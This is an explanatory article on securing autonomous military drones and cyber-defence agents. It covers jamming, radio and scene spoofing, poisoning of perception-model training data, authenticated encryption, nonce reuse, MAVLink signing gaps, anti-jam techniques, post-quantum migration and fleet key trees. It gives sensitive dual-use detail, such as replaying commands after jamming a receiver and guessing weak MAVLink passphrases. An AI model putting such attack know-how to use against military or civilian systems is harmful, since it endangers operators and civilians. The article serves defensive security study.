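# Securing the communications, sensors and training data of autonomous military agents

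## What does an autonomous military agent rely on, and how can an enemy interfere?

An autonomous military agent is a system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with little or no human input at each step. Examples include drones, ground robots, and programs that monitor a military computer network and respond to intruders. All of them rely on information from outside: radio messages, satellite signals, camera images, text, and models trained months earlier on data from elsewhere. Armies use them in contested environments, where an enemy tries to block, intercept or falsify signals and data. Securing an agent therefore means protecting the information and models it relies on as well as the agent itself.

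*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a summary of a NATO workshop on software agents, predicted that most mobile platforms would suffer "forced connection losses". These would severely impair any agent that needed a link for its orders, its computing power or its coordination with other agents, and the paper left open whether such an agent would be worth the trouble in unreliable surroundings. Designers in Ukraine have since responded to connection losses by moving more of the work on board.

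### One drone and its inputs

For example, a small fixed-wing reconnaissance drone might be flying to photograph a supply road behind enemy lines. An operator steers it by radio and watches its video. Twenty minutes into the flight, the drone loses radio contact.

A timer on board counts the seconds since the last valid command. When it reaches a set limit, the autopilot switches to its lost-link behaviour, the routine its planners programmed for when it can no longer reach its operator. The aircraft might circle and wait, fly home, or carry on with the mission, as this one does. An enemy with a strong enough transmitter can trigger this behaviour at will by jamming the link.

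To carry on, the drone must determine its position. A receiver for GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou) computes position and time from very faint radio signals. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Adding up these measurements gives a position without any outside signal, but the error grows by the minute. A barometer and a compass help with height and heading. The camera can also help. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian officials describe drones that work out their position by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with satellite images loaded before the flight.

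The camera images also go to a perception model, a neural network that turns each picture into labels and locations, such as a truck in one corner with a score of 0.91. The planner uses those labels, the estimated position, the battery level and the mission file (the route, the forbidden areas and what to photograph) to choose the next waypoint. The flight controller then turns the waypoint into movements of the motor and control surfaces, using the inertial sensors to correct them many times a second. It cannot check whether the waypoint makes sense. If the position estimate is off by five kilometres, the drone will end up about five kilometres from where it should be, even though the controller is working correctly.

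*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents that control physical equipment, describes their operation as an observe-reason-act loop. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next. If a drone strays off course, it photographs the wrong terrain and bases its next decision on those images.

During the flight, this drone depends on the operator's commands, satellite signals, inertial, barometric and compass readings, camera images, a clock and, if it flies in a group, messages from the other drones. Before take-off, somebody had to supply the mission file, the maps, the cryptographic keys, the flight software, the perception model, the model's training data and the chips that run it all. For a software agent, Kott and colleagues list network traffic, event logs, hardware readings, data from the operating system, and high-level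 inputs such as mission goals.

### Four properties that can fail separately

Security engineers want information to have four properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it. Authenticity means that it comes from its stated sender, and availability means that it arrives when the agent needs it.

Availability, confidentiality, integrity and authenticity can each fail while the others hold. Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise so that it cannot be received, makes the drone's link unavailable, but an enemy who jams an encrypted link learns nothing of what the operator was sending. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted video feed breaches confidentiality while the pictures keep arriving on time and unchanged. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee integrity. With some ciphers, an attacker can flip chosen bits in a message he cannot read,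 and the receiver decrypts the altered version with no sign that anything is wrong. A forged command can arrive exactly as the forger sent it, so its integrity is intact even though it is not authentic.

A harder problem arises when an enemy feeds false signals to the agent's sensors. Suppose an enemy transmitter imitates the navigation satellites, and the drone's receiver computes a position five kilometres east of the true one. The drone encrypts that position, attaches proof of its identity and sends it home. Nobody has read, changed, forged or delayed the message, so all four properties hold, but the reported position is false. Cryptography protects a message on its way from sender to receiver, but it cannot correct false data from the sender's sensor.

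A strike in Ukraine shows that a drone can be immune to jamming of its control link and still expose its data to whoever recovers the wreck. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer reported the case for the New York Times. Human operators had sent the drone towards the station, but Ukrainian specialists concluded that onboard software picked the final target. The aircraft had no remote-control antennas, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, and the half-dozen drones in the group emitted no radio traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. There was therefore no control link to jam and no radio traffic to intercept. But the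 computing modules that investigators recovered were unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object that the software was to attack.

### Keys, signatures and trained models

Most protection of messages starts from a shared key, a secret number that both ends hold. In authenticated encryption, the sender uses the key to scramble the message and compute a short tag from it. The receiver uses the same key to unscramble the message and check the tag. If the message has been altered, the tag won't match. This method is fast enough for small processors, but anyone who obtains the key can both read and forge messages, so one captured drone endangers every link that uses the same key.

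Public-key cryptography gives each party a private key, which never leaves its owner, and a matching public key, which anybody may have. Computing the private key from the public one would take too long to be feasible. Two parties can use their key pairs to agree on a new shared key while the enemy is listening, provided each can confirm that the other's public key is genuine. Public-key cryptography requires more computation than shared-key encryption, so systems tend to use it to set up a conversation and then switch to the shared key.

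A digital signature uses such a key pair to prove origin. The owner computes s = Sign(private key, message), and anyone can run Verify(public key, message, s), which succeeds only if that private key signed exactly that message. This suits software updates well because the drone needs only the public key to check an update, so an enemy who takes the drone apart won't find the private key needed to sign a fake one. Authentication means proving that a message or signal comes from the claimed sender and has not been changed. Both signatures and shared-key tags provide it.

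Perception models need a different explanation, because nobody writes down a rule for recognising a truck. Developers collect N examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. A model f contains a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and training is the search for values of θ that make the average error small:

(1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L measures how far the model's answer for an image is from the correct label. After training, the developers usually freeze θ and load it onto the drone. An attacker can alter the image x that the camera takes during the mission without changing θ, or he can change θ itself by altering the training examples. Because the learned rule exists only as a large set of numbers, an engineer can't find the damage by reading the code.

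### Jamming, spoofing and data poisoning

Most attacks can be sorted by when they act and what the attacker has to reach. Spoofing means feeding a receiver, sensor or program a false input made to pass as a true one. It acts during the mission, either through the air (imitation satellite signals, forged commands) or through the scene in front of the camera. Replay, which means recording a genuine message and sending it again later, also acts during the mission. Data poisoning takes place before the drone takes off and means altering the data a model is trained on so that the model behaves as the attacker wants.

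| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker must reach | Effect on the example drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | During the mission | The air around the receiver | Commands or satellite signals stop arriving |
| Spoofing by radio | During the mission | The air around the receiver | False position, or a forged command |
| Spoofing through the scene | During the mission | Whatever the camera looks at | A real truck goes unnoticed, or a decoy passes for one |
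| Data poisoning | Before the mission, perhaps by months | The supply of images, labels or ready-made models | The same error on every drone that carries the model |
| Tampering or capture | Before the mission, or after the drone's loss | The hardware | Altered software, or keys, maps and model in enemy hands |

Defenders can readily detect jamming of the control link, because the operator's screen goes blank, whereas spoofing works best when nobody notices it. Poisoning the training data requires patience and access, and the attacker cannot adjust it once the model is deployed, but one success affects the whole fleet. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by jamming the link to cut off the human operator and then deceiving the sensors the agent still relies on.

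Other lists divide the threats differently. In LBC's *Every new AI military drone creates a target for enemy hackers*, Graeme Stewart of Check Point, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, named three routes of attack: jamming, interference with the signal between drone and operator, and attacks on the command systems that launch and direct the drones. The third route shows that the agent also depends on its ground station for inputs. Hatami and colleagues sort threats by the surface the attacker uses (user, other agents or environment), by the kind of fake, and by the attacker's means, from opportunists with public tools to those who can compromise a supplier. They also warn that generative models can now synthesise thermal readings or laser scans consistent enough with physics to pass standard anomaly checks. Their worked example is a power grid, so it remains to be shown how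 far this applies to a drone's sensors in combat.

### Why electronic warfare moved the work on board

Jamming is widespread along Ukraine's front. Trench Art quotes an essay by Jajcay, a former drone-team member who came home disillusioned with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed. Radio noise cut them off too easily. If the link fails most often near the target, the obvious remedy is a drone that can fly that part of the route without it.

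The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells drones with an onboard computer that can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot flew one towards a moving car, selected the car on his monitor, waited for a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the stick. The onboard computer then steered the drone. The head of the company's test team claims that such drones are hard to jam, but the test took place in a field outside Kyiv, and NPR's account mentions no jammer.

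Trench Art goes further, claiming that AI guidance has "largely solved" the problem Jajcay encountered. This claim seems too strong. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. These drones receive the pilot's commands through a trailing cable, so they have no radio control signal to jam and don't need AI. One force's choice doesn't settle the question for the whole army, but units would have less reason to use cables if onboard AI guidance had completely solved jamming.

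Onboard AI also creates vulnerabilities that the cable avoids. Military analysts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explain that a drone can continue without its operator by matching its camera's view against stored images, and the article suggests that in a certain sense electronic warfare cannot confuse such a drone. That is fair for the control link, but the drone now depends on the camera, the stored images and the model, which an enemy can attack. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition, though nobody has shown whether this works.

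An autonomous agent also depends on its training data. According to NPR, The Fourth Law's network learned to recognise vehicles from hours of combat footage. Everyone who films, labels or stores that footage is part of the drone's supply chain. In a way, so is the enemy, because it controls how its vehicles look in the footage.

### How much autonomy is in use in late 2026

Ukraine's forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, equal to half of one per cent of the roughly two million drones of all kinds the country produced that year. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying the model made by just one company, The Fourth Law, according to NPR.

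Most of this autonomy helps with part of a flight. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls it "task-level autonomy", which covers tracking, assisted navigation and guidance at the end of the flight. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in March 2026 as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in the critical decision. In the looser "on the loop" arrangement, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses both and that a human should make the final decision.

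Some systems have gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 with no human oversight. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike is stronger, though it comes from the Ukrainian side. By December, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, was describing a mixed Russian fleet in which some AI-equipped drones flew fully autonomously and others combined remote and automatic control (reported in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*).

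Lee says that nobody should use the recognition software without a human operator, because it produces many false positives. One of UNN's experts worries about long flights. Over 200 kilometres, an error may occur and the drone could end up threatening friendly troops or civilians. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* makes the opposite case, that there are already more targets than any operator can review and that engagements happen too fast for humans to react.

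An operator who looks at the picture before a strike can catch errors caused by sensor deception or a poisoned model. He may notice that the "truck" is a painted sheet, or that the river is on the wrong side of the road. Jamming the drone's link to the operator removes this check just as the drone begins to rely on its own sensors alone.

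## What does encryption protect on a radio link, and what does it leave open?

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. According to the excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), Shiite fighters regularly picked up the feeds with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95 online. Some of the aircraft sent their video over an unprotected link, so the fighters did not have to break any encryption. US officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the word "hack" because it led readers to imagine insurgents steering armed aircraft.

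Washington had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it, according to The Daily Beast (2009). The Journal, quoted by Willison (2009) in *17th December 2009*, reported that the link stayed open partly because a fix would have caused delays and raised the price of the aircraft. It also reported that some officials feared encryption would make it harder to share urgent video within the US military and with allies. After the story broke, an unnamed defence official told reporters that the military had dealt with the problem, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

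Cheap first-person-view drones have brought the same weakness back in Ukraine. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes technicians on both sides trying to intercept or jam the pilots' video feeds. Analogue video is the easiest to detect and jam. It is also hard to encrypt, because the transmitter sends the picture as a continuously varying signal, without digital bits that a cipher could scramble. UNITED24 Media describes the ZORKO, a portable Ukrainian detector that shows soldiers the video from an approaching Russian drone, but does not test it. Russian forces also intercept video, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that one captured feed revealed how a Ukrainian drone locks on to its target and continues after it loses the signal.

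All of these cases concern video. An engineer told GIS Reports that Russia's jammers try to blind the pilot with static, not to seize control of the drone. But an enemy who could forge commands could redirect the drone, so the command link needs proof of origin as well as secrecy.

### How authenticated encryption works

Authenticated encryption starts from the shared key, here called K. For each message the sender also picks a nonce N, a number that it uses only once with that key. The nonce doesn't have to be secret. Two common methods, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, then work roughly like this:

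1. The sender's cipher turns K and N into a keystream S, a run of bits as long as the message that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The sender combines the keystream with the message P bit by bit, C = P ⊕ S, where ⊕ flips a bit of P wherever S has a 1. The result C is the ciphertext.
3. From the key, the nonce, the ciphertext and any header that must stay readable (such as the drone's address), the sender computes a tag T, usually 16 bytes long.
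4. The sender transmits the header, N, C and T.
5. The receiver computes the tag again from what arrived. If the two tags differ, it drops the message. If they match, it regenerates S and recovers P = C ⊕ S.

Without the tag, flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of P, so an attacker who knows where the altitude is stored in a message can change it. He can also correct an ordinary checksum to match, because it uses no secret. Some early proposals for drones had this gap. *MAVSec* (2019), for example, proposed encrypting message contents with AES in modes that provide confidentiality but no tag.

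A tag doesn't stop replay either, because a recorded command still matches its tag an hour later. The usual defence is a counter, which can also serve as the nonce. The sender numbers its messages in order. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message with an equal or lower one. On links that deliver messages out of order, the receiver keeps a short list of recent numbers instead.

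An enemy can get past the counter by jamming the drone's receiver while recording a command, then sending the command later. The drone accepts it because it has never seen that command's number. A timestamp limits the delay, but only if both clocks agree. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype command system, built with the Portuguese Army, whose nodes discard any message outside a 400-millisecond window. That window is strict enough for Wi-Fi, but on the army's tactical radios a message took about 400 milliseconds to travel one way, which leaves almost no margin.

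### Why a nonce must never repeat

Suppose a radio encrypts two messages with the same key and the same nonce. Both get the same keystream, and an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If a radio encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to cancel out the keystream. If he can then guess one message, he can read the other without knowing the key. Drone traffic is easy to guess because a status message contains nearly the same bytes every second. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce also lets an attacker work out the secret value used to compute authentication tags, which he can use to forge messages.

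If a drone keeps its nonce counter only in memory, a battery change can reset it to zero, and if the key stays the same, the drone reuses every nonce from the previous flight. Nonces also repeat if the drone and the ground station share one key and both start counting from zero. In Rebolo and colleagues' design, the two ends avoid this by agreeing on new keys for each session, one for each direction. Another option is AES-GCM-SIV, an encryption method designed to limit the damage from repeated nonces. If a nonce repeats, an eavesdropper learns only whether the two messages were identical. The sender has to process each message twice, but this matters little for short commands.

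### MAVLink 2 and its optional signatures

MAVLink is the message format of ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that its first version had no encryption or authentication, so anyone who could transmit on the right frequency could inject commands. MAVLink 2 added optional signing, which authenticates messages but leaves them readable.

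MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the specification, adds 13 bytes to each message: one byte to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for the signature. Both ends store the same 32-byte key. The signature is the first 48 bits of a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of its input:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

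MAVLink's message signature is a shared-key tag rather than a public-key signature, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* calls the method HMAC-SHA256, but HMAC applies the hash twice and the MAVLink specification applies it only once. A single hash with the key in front can let an attacker add data to a signed message and compute a valid signature for the longer version, but the attacker would need the full 256-bit hash, and MAVLink sends only 48 bits of it.

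Each random guess at a 48-bit signature has a chance of one in 2⁴⁸, or about one in 281 trillion, of being right. An attacker who filled a 19,200 bit/s link with forged 34-byte messages could make about 70 guesses a second and would need, on average, more than 100,000 years to succeed. A weak password is a greater danger. The specification allows an operator to make the key by hashing a typed phrase, and an enemy who has recorded one signed message can test likely phrases as fast as his own computer will run.

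A receiver drops a signed message if the signature is wrong, or if the timestamp is older than the last one on the same link or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. The timestamp checks protect well against replay as long as the drone keeps its latest timestamp across restarts. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, PX4 saves the timestamp when a key is installed and again at an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The drone then typically restarts with the timestamp saved when its key was installed. It could accept replayed commands recorded since then, until a newer genuine message moves the timestamp forward. An encryption layer that stored its nonce counter the same way would have a worse problem, because it would start repeating nonces.

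PX4 leaves message signing off by default. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes signing as often disabled in practice. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message (radio status, reports of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings) because some of the equipment that sends them can't sign, so an enemy could still send a false collision warning. The key is stored on the drone's memory card, where anyone who picks up the drone can read it (see the next section on captured keys).

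### Does signing work, and what does it cost?

*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MAVLink signing on a simulated 5G network. 5G protects the radio hop between the drone and the base station, but commands are in clear text again at the base station. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken control of a base station and was rewriting navigation commands as they passed through. The simulated drone followed the attacker's route while the operator's screen showed a normal session. Encrypting the next stretch of the network made no difference because the attacker altered the commands before they reached it. With signing on, the drone rejected every altered command.

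Commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive with or without signing. When the researchers set the ground station's clock to 1 January 2020, the drone refused its commands too, so a wrong clock can cut off the legitimate operator. The test ran in software, with scripts standing in for the autopilot and no radio transmissions, and the researchers don't claim that taking over a base station is easy. The result is still a good reason to protect commands end to end, from the operator's station to the drone, so that nothing in between can alter them unnoticed.

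On a slow radio, the extra bytes matter more than the extra computing. MAVLink's heartbeat, the short message a drone typically sends every second to show it is still there, is 21 bytes long, with a 10-byte header, 9 bytes of content and a 2-byte checksum. Signing increases the length to 34 bytes, and authenticated encryption with a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag increases it from 21 to 49. The table gives the time each version occupies the channel, first at 19,200 bit/s, the low end for common MAVLink radios, and then at about 4,900 bit/s, the rate Rebolo and colleagues measured on their tactical radios.

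| Heartbeat message | Size | Time at 19,200 bit/s | Time at 4,900 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21 bytes | 9 ms | 34 ms |
| Signed | 34 bytes | 14 ms | 56 ms |
| Encrypted with nonce and tag | 49 bytes | 20 ms | 80 ms |

The heartbeat's overhead is close to the worst case because the message is so short. The signature adds about 5% to a full-length MAVLink message of 267 bytes. A designer can also reduce the overhead by having both ends keep count, so that the sender transmits only the last few bits of the nonce.

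*Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), a survey, warned that AES-GCM and Poly1305 would make packets longer, add delay and use more of the autopilot's energy. Later measurements suggest that computing is a small part of the delay. In the Portuguese prototype, processing took between 1 and 2.7 milliseconds per message, against a round trip of more than 800 milliseconds on the tactical radio. The "drone" in that test was a tablet computer, though, and a real autopilot's processor might be slower. Rebolo and colleagues cite a test by Tüfekci and colleagues on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, connected to a drone's flight controller. ChaCha20-Poly1305 was the fastest of the authenticated ciphers, while AES-OCB3 needed the least processor time and AES-CCM the least memory.

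Setting up a session is the slow part, because the two ends must exchange certificates, check them and agree on keys. This took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over the tactical radios. Once connected, the tactical radios could easily carry commands, which needed only about 250 bit/s, but not the drone's telemetry, which needed about 32,000 bit/s. Rebolo and colleagues therefore reserve the tactical radio for traffic between commanders and ground stations and keep the drone on a faster link.

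### What encryption can't prevent

Encryption does not protect against jamming, and it can make a noisy link less useful. A pilot can often still fly by an analogue picture full of static, but a receiver that checks authentication tags discards a message with a single wrong bit unless an error-correcting code repairs it first.

An enemy may not need a jammer if the drone uses a shared network. Sonaglio and colleagues connected three devices, one of them hostile, to a commercial Nokia 5G core. The hostile device caused 5.7% of commands to be lost by sending a modest stream of junk traffic to the port that the drone link used. When the attack bounced traffic off another machine, 16% were lost. The network still showed the drone as connected. Better encryption wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the attacker never read or altered the contents of a command.

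Encryption also does not hide the transmitter. A direction finder can detect a radio sending encrypted video as easily as one sending unencrypted video. Two direction finders some distance apart can each measure the direction of the signal, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. The length and timing of messages also reveal information. A steady, heavy stream from the air is probably video, and a burst of short messages towards a drone may mean that somebody is about to act. Soldiers whose detector could no longer show an enemy drone's video because it was encrypted could still learn that a drone was near.

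### Making the signal harder to jam or find

Armies distinguish between communications security, which protects the content, and transmission security, which protects the signal. Most transmission security techniques also use a secret key, but to control how the radio transmits.

In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver jump together between channels in an order computed from a shared key. A jammer without the key must either target some of the channels or spread its power over all of them. If it spreads its power over 64 channels, as in the band that Rebolo and colleagues used, each channel receives a sixty-fourth of the power. If it concentrates on a quarter of the channels, it can destroy a quarter of the hops, so the sender needs an error-correcting code that allows the missing data to be rebuilt. A fast jammer may also detect each hop and follow it. Hopping more quickly defeats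 this, because the sender has moved on by the time the jamming arrives. Hopping requires precise clocks, more complicated radios and a wide stretch of spectrum, which other friendly units also want. GIS Reports describes Russian jammers that scan wide frequency ranges from high ground well behind the front, so hopping within a narrow band would help little against them.

Spread spectrum uses the whole band all the time. The sender multiplies its slow data signal by a very fast pseudo-random code, which spreads the signal's power thinly over a much wider band. The receiver multiplies what it picks up by the same code. This gathers the wanted signal back into a narrow band and spreads the jamming out, so the receiver can filter most of it away. The advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the ratio of the bandwidth to the data rate. For 10 kbit/s of data in 10 MHz of bandwidth:

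10 × log₁₀(10,000,000 / 10,000) = 30 dB

Thirty decibels (dB) is a factor of 1,000. If an operator 10 km from the drone and a jammer 1 km from it each transmit one watt, with similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times (20 dB) stronger than the command, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. With 30 dB of processing gain, the command ends up 10 dB above the jamming and the drone can probably decode it. If the enemy switches to a 100-watt jammer, the command ends up 10 dB below the jamming and the link fails. Spread spectrum therefore increases the power needed to jam the link but does not make jamming impossible. It also helps little with video, because a 5 Mbit/s stream would need 5 GHz of bandwidth for the same gain.

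A directional antenna concentrates power in a beam and is less sensitive to signals from outside it. On a drone flying towards the enemy, an antenna that points back to the operator rejects much of the jamming from ahead. The operator's antenna is less protected because it has to point at the drone, and so also towards any jammer behind it. Directional antennas add weight, and a person or mechanism has to keep them aimed as the aircraft banks and turns.

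Covert transmission tries to keep the enemy from noticing that there is a signal. *China develops UAV defenses from spoofing detection to covert links* (Seibo, 2025) reports on a survey by Yang and colleagues of such methods for drones. Some exploit the listener's uncertainty about background noise or the transmitter's power, and others use multiple antennas or very high frequencies. Hiding the signal keeps the data rate low. If the listener knows the noise level exactly, the amount of data that a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the transmission time, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as long. The listener's uncertainty about the noise loosens this limit, which is why so many of the methods rely on it. A simpler option for a drone that can act by itself is to stay silent and store its photographs until it returns, but then its commander gets them late and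 can't call it off.

### Replacing the radio with a cable

A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a cable thinner than fishing line, so an enemy has no radio link to intercept, locate or jam. The Atlantic Council puts the range at over 30 km and says Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Russian forces have since fitted the cable to cheap Molniya aircraft, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russian military bloggers claim ranges of 20 km and 40 km for these aircraft, and the difference is a reason for caution about both figures.

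A fibre-optic cable limits how far a drone can go and takes up weight that could have been used for battery or explosive. It can also break; a Ukrainian commander of ground robots told Euromaidan Press (2025) that other drones crossing the cable's path could cut it. Most such systems now carry a backup radio for this reason. The backup, which takes over when the cable fails, needs the same encryption, authentication and protection against jamming as any other radio.

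### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most systems now use to agree on keys and sign data. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree on when somebody will. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that the US is replacing those methods anyway because military systems stay in service for decades and their data can remain sensitive for even longer. An enemy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it after acquiring such a computer.

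The suite, CNSA 2.0, keeps AES with 256-bit keys because quantum computers should be much less effective against shared-key ciphers than against public-key ones. It replaces the public-key algorithms with ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for digital signatures, and also allows two older methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software. A drone that already uses AES-256 with keys loaded before take-off therefore has less to change than one that negotiates keys by radio. The NSA considers pre-installed shared keys a better near-term option than unvalidated quantum-resistant software.

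These rules cover weapon systems, according to the NSA slides *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026). New purchases for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027. Equipment that cannot support the new algorithms must be retired by the end of 2030, and the algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031. Specific product types have exceptions, and products that the NSA's validation programmes have already approved keep their approval until it expires. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets end-of-2030 and end-of-2031 deadlines for the most important civilian federal systems. It leaves national security systems to the NSA, which must report on their progress every year.

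The January date looks hard to meet. Commercial products generally need government validation of their cryptography, and *The 2027 Procurement Gate*, a commentator's analysis, cites an average wait of 579 days in early 2024. At that pace, a product submitted in October 2026 would be validated in spring 2028. The June order directs the Commerce Department to speed up validation.

Stern's slides show why a partial switch to quantum-resistant cryptography helps secrecy more than authentication. If 99% of the devices on a network have switched, about 98% of connections between two devices are safe from eavesdropping, because both devices must have switched (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But as long as the network accepts any of the old credentials, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge one and pose as another device. Software signatures are the most urgent case, because the part of a drone that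 checks them is often fixed for the life of the hardware, so a drone built today with an old-style check may be impossible to upgrade later.

The new algorithms run quickly enough. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) reports a median signing time of 0.89 milliseconds on an embedded processor for ML-DSA-44, a smaller version than the one the NSA requires. The main difficulty on a radio link is the size of the signatures. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long and takes about 3.9 seconds to send at 9,600 bit/s, while a 96-byte signature of the kind it replaces takes 0.08 seconds. Signing every heartbeat with ML-DSA-87 would add a signature 220 times as long as the message, and the radio would still be sending it when the next three heartbeats were due.

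Agreeing on a key takes less data. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes an exchange between a drone and its ground station that takes 13,696 bits, or 1.4 seconds at 9,600 bit/s. Nearly all of those bits are the key and ciphertext of Kyber-512. The required algorithm, ML-KEM-1024, is closely related, but its key and ciphertext are about twice as large.

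A complete session set-up is longer, since each end also has to prove who it is. If each end sends a certificate containing its public key and the issuer's signature, plus a fresh signature of its own, all with ML-DSA-87, the total including the ML-KEM-1024 exchange is nearly 27,000 bytes. Sending this takes about 22 seconds at 9,600 bit/s, or 44 seconds on the Portuguese tactical radio, if no packets are lost. That delay is tolerable once, and a crew can avoid most of it by setting up the session over a cable or Wi-Fi before take-off. After that, the drone and its operator can protect each command with the shared key, which adds only a few dozen bytes.

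## How are keys managed when drones are cut off or captured?

A shared key protects commands only as long as the enemy doesn't have it. Drones crash, run out of battery or land behind enemy lines. According to *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, a paper on software agents that defend military devices, adversaries can be expected to try to capture such devices. If a captured drone still holds a valid key, an enemy who extracts it can read the traffic and send messages that pass authentication.

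The same paper describes an imagined attack in which an agent, cut off from its command node, asks two neighbouring agents for advice. One reply arrives late with an invalid signature, so the agent rejects it and concludes that the sender may be compromised. An enemy who had stolen the neighbour's signing key could have produced a valid signature and passed this check. A later section covers captured members that lie with valid keys. The damage from a stolen key depends largely on who else uses it and how quickly they can stop using it.

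### One fleet key, separate keys or a tree

The simplest arrangement is to load the same key into every drone. Every drone can then decrypt messages from any other, and a commander can reach them all with one message. But capturing one drone exposes the whole fleet, and the operators can't safely send a replacement key encrypted with the old one, because the enemy would decrypt it too.

Wallner, Harder and Agee of the NSA compared ways for a large group to share a key and replace it after a compromise in *Key Management for Multicast* (1999). In the manual method, the group orders spare keys in advance and switches to one of them when it loses a member. They considered this much too slow for most real-time uses, because somebody has to deliver the keys. Storing the spares on the drones would speed up the switch, but a captured drone would have them too.

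Another method gives each drone its own key, shared only with a controller, in addition to the group key. After a capture, the controller makes a new group key and sends it to each remaining drone, encrypted with that drone's own key. In a group of 1,024, this takes 1,023 messages.

Wallner and colleagues recommend arranging the keys in a tree. In the binary version, each branching point has two branches below it, and the drones sit at the ends of the lowest branches. The controller shares each branching point's key with all the drones below that point, so the key at the top is the group key. With 1,024 (2¹⁰) drones, there are ten branching points above each drone, including the top, so each drone stores those ten keys and its own, eleven in total.

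When the enemy captures a drone, the controller replaces the ten shared keys that the drone knew, from the bottom up:

1. Only one other drone shares the lowest key. The controller sends it the replacement, encrypted with that drone's own key.
2. One level up, the controller sends the next replacement twice. It encrypts one copy with the key it has just replaced and the other with the key of the neighbouring branch, which the captured drone never had.
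3. It repeats this at each level until it has replaced the group key at the top.

The total is 1 + (9 × 2) = 19 messages. A 32-byte key with a nonce and a tag takes 60 bytes, so sending all 19 messages over a 9,600 bit/s radio takes about one second, compared with 51 seconds for the 1,023 separate messages.

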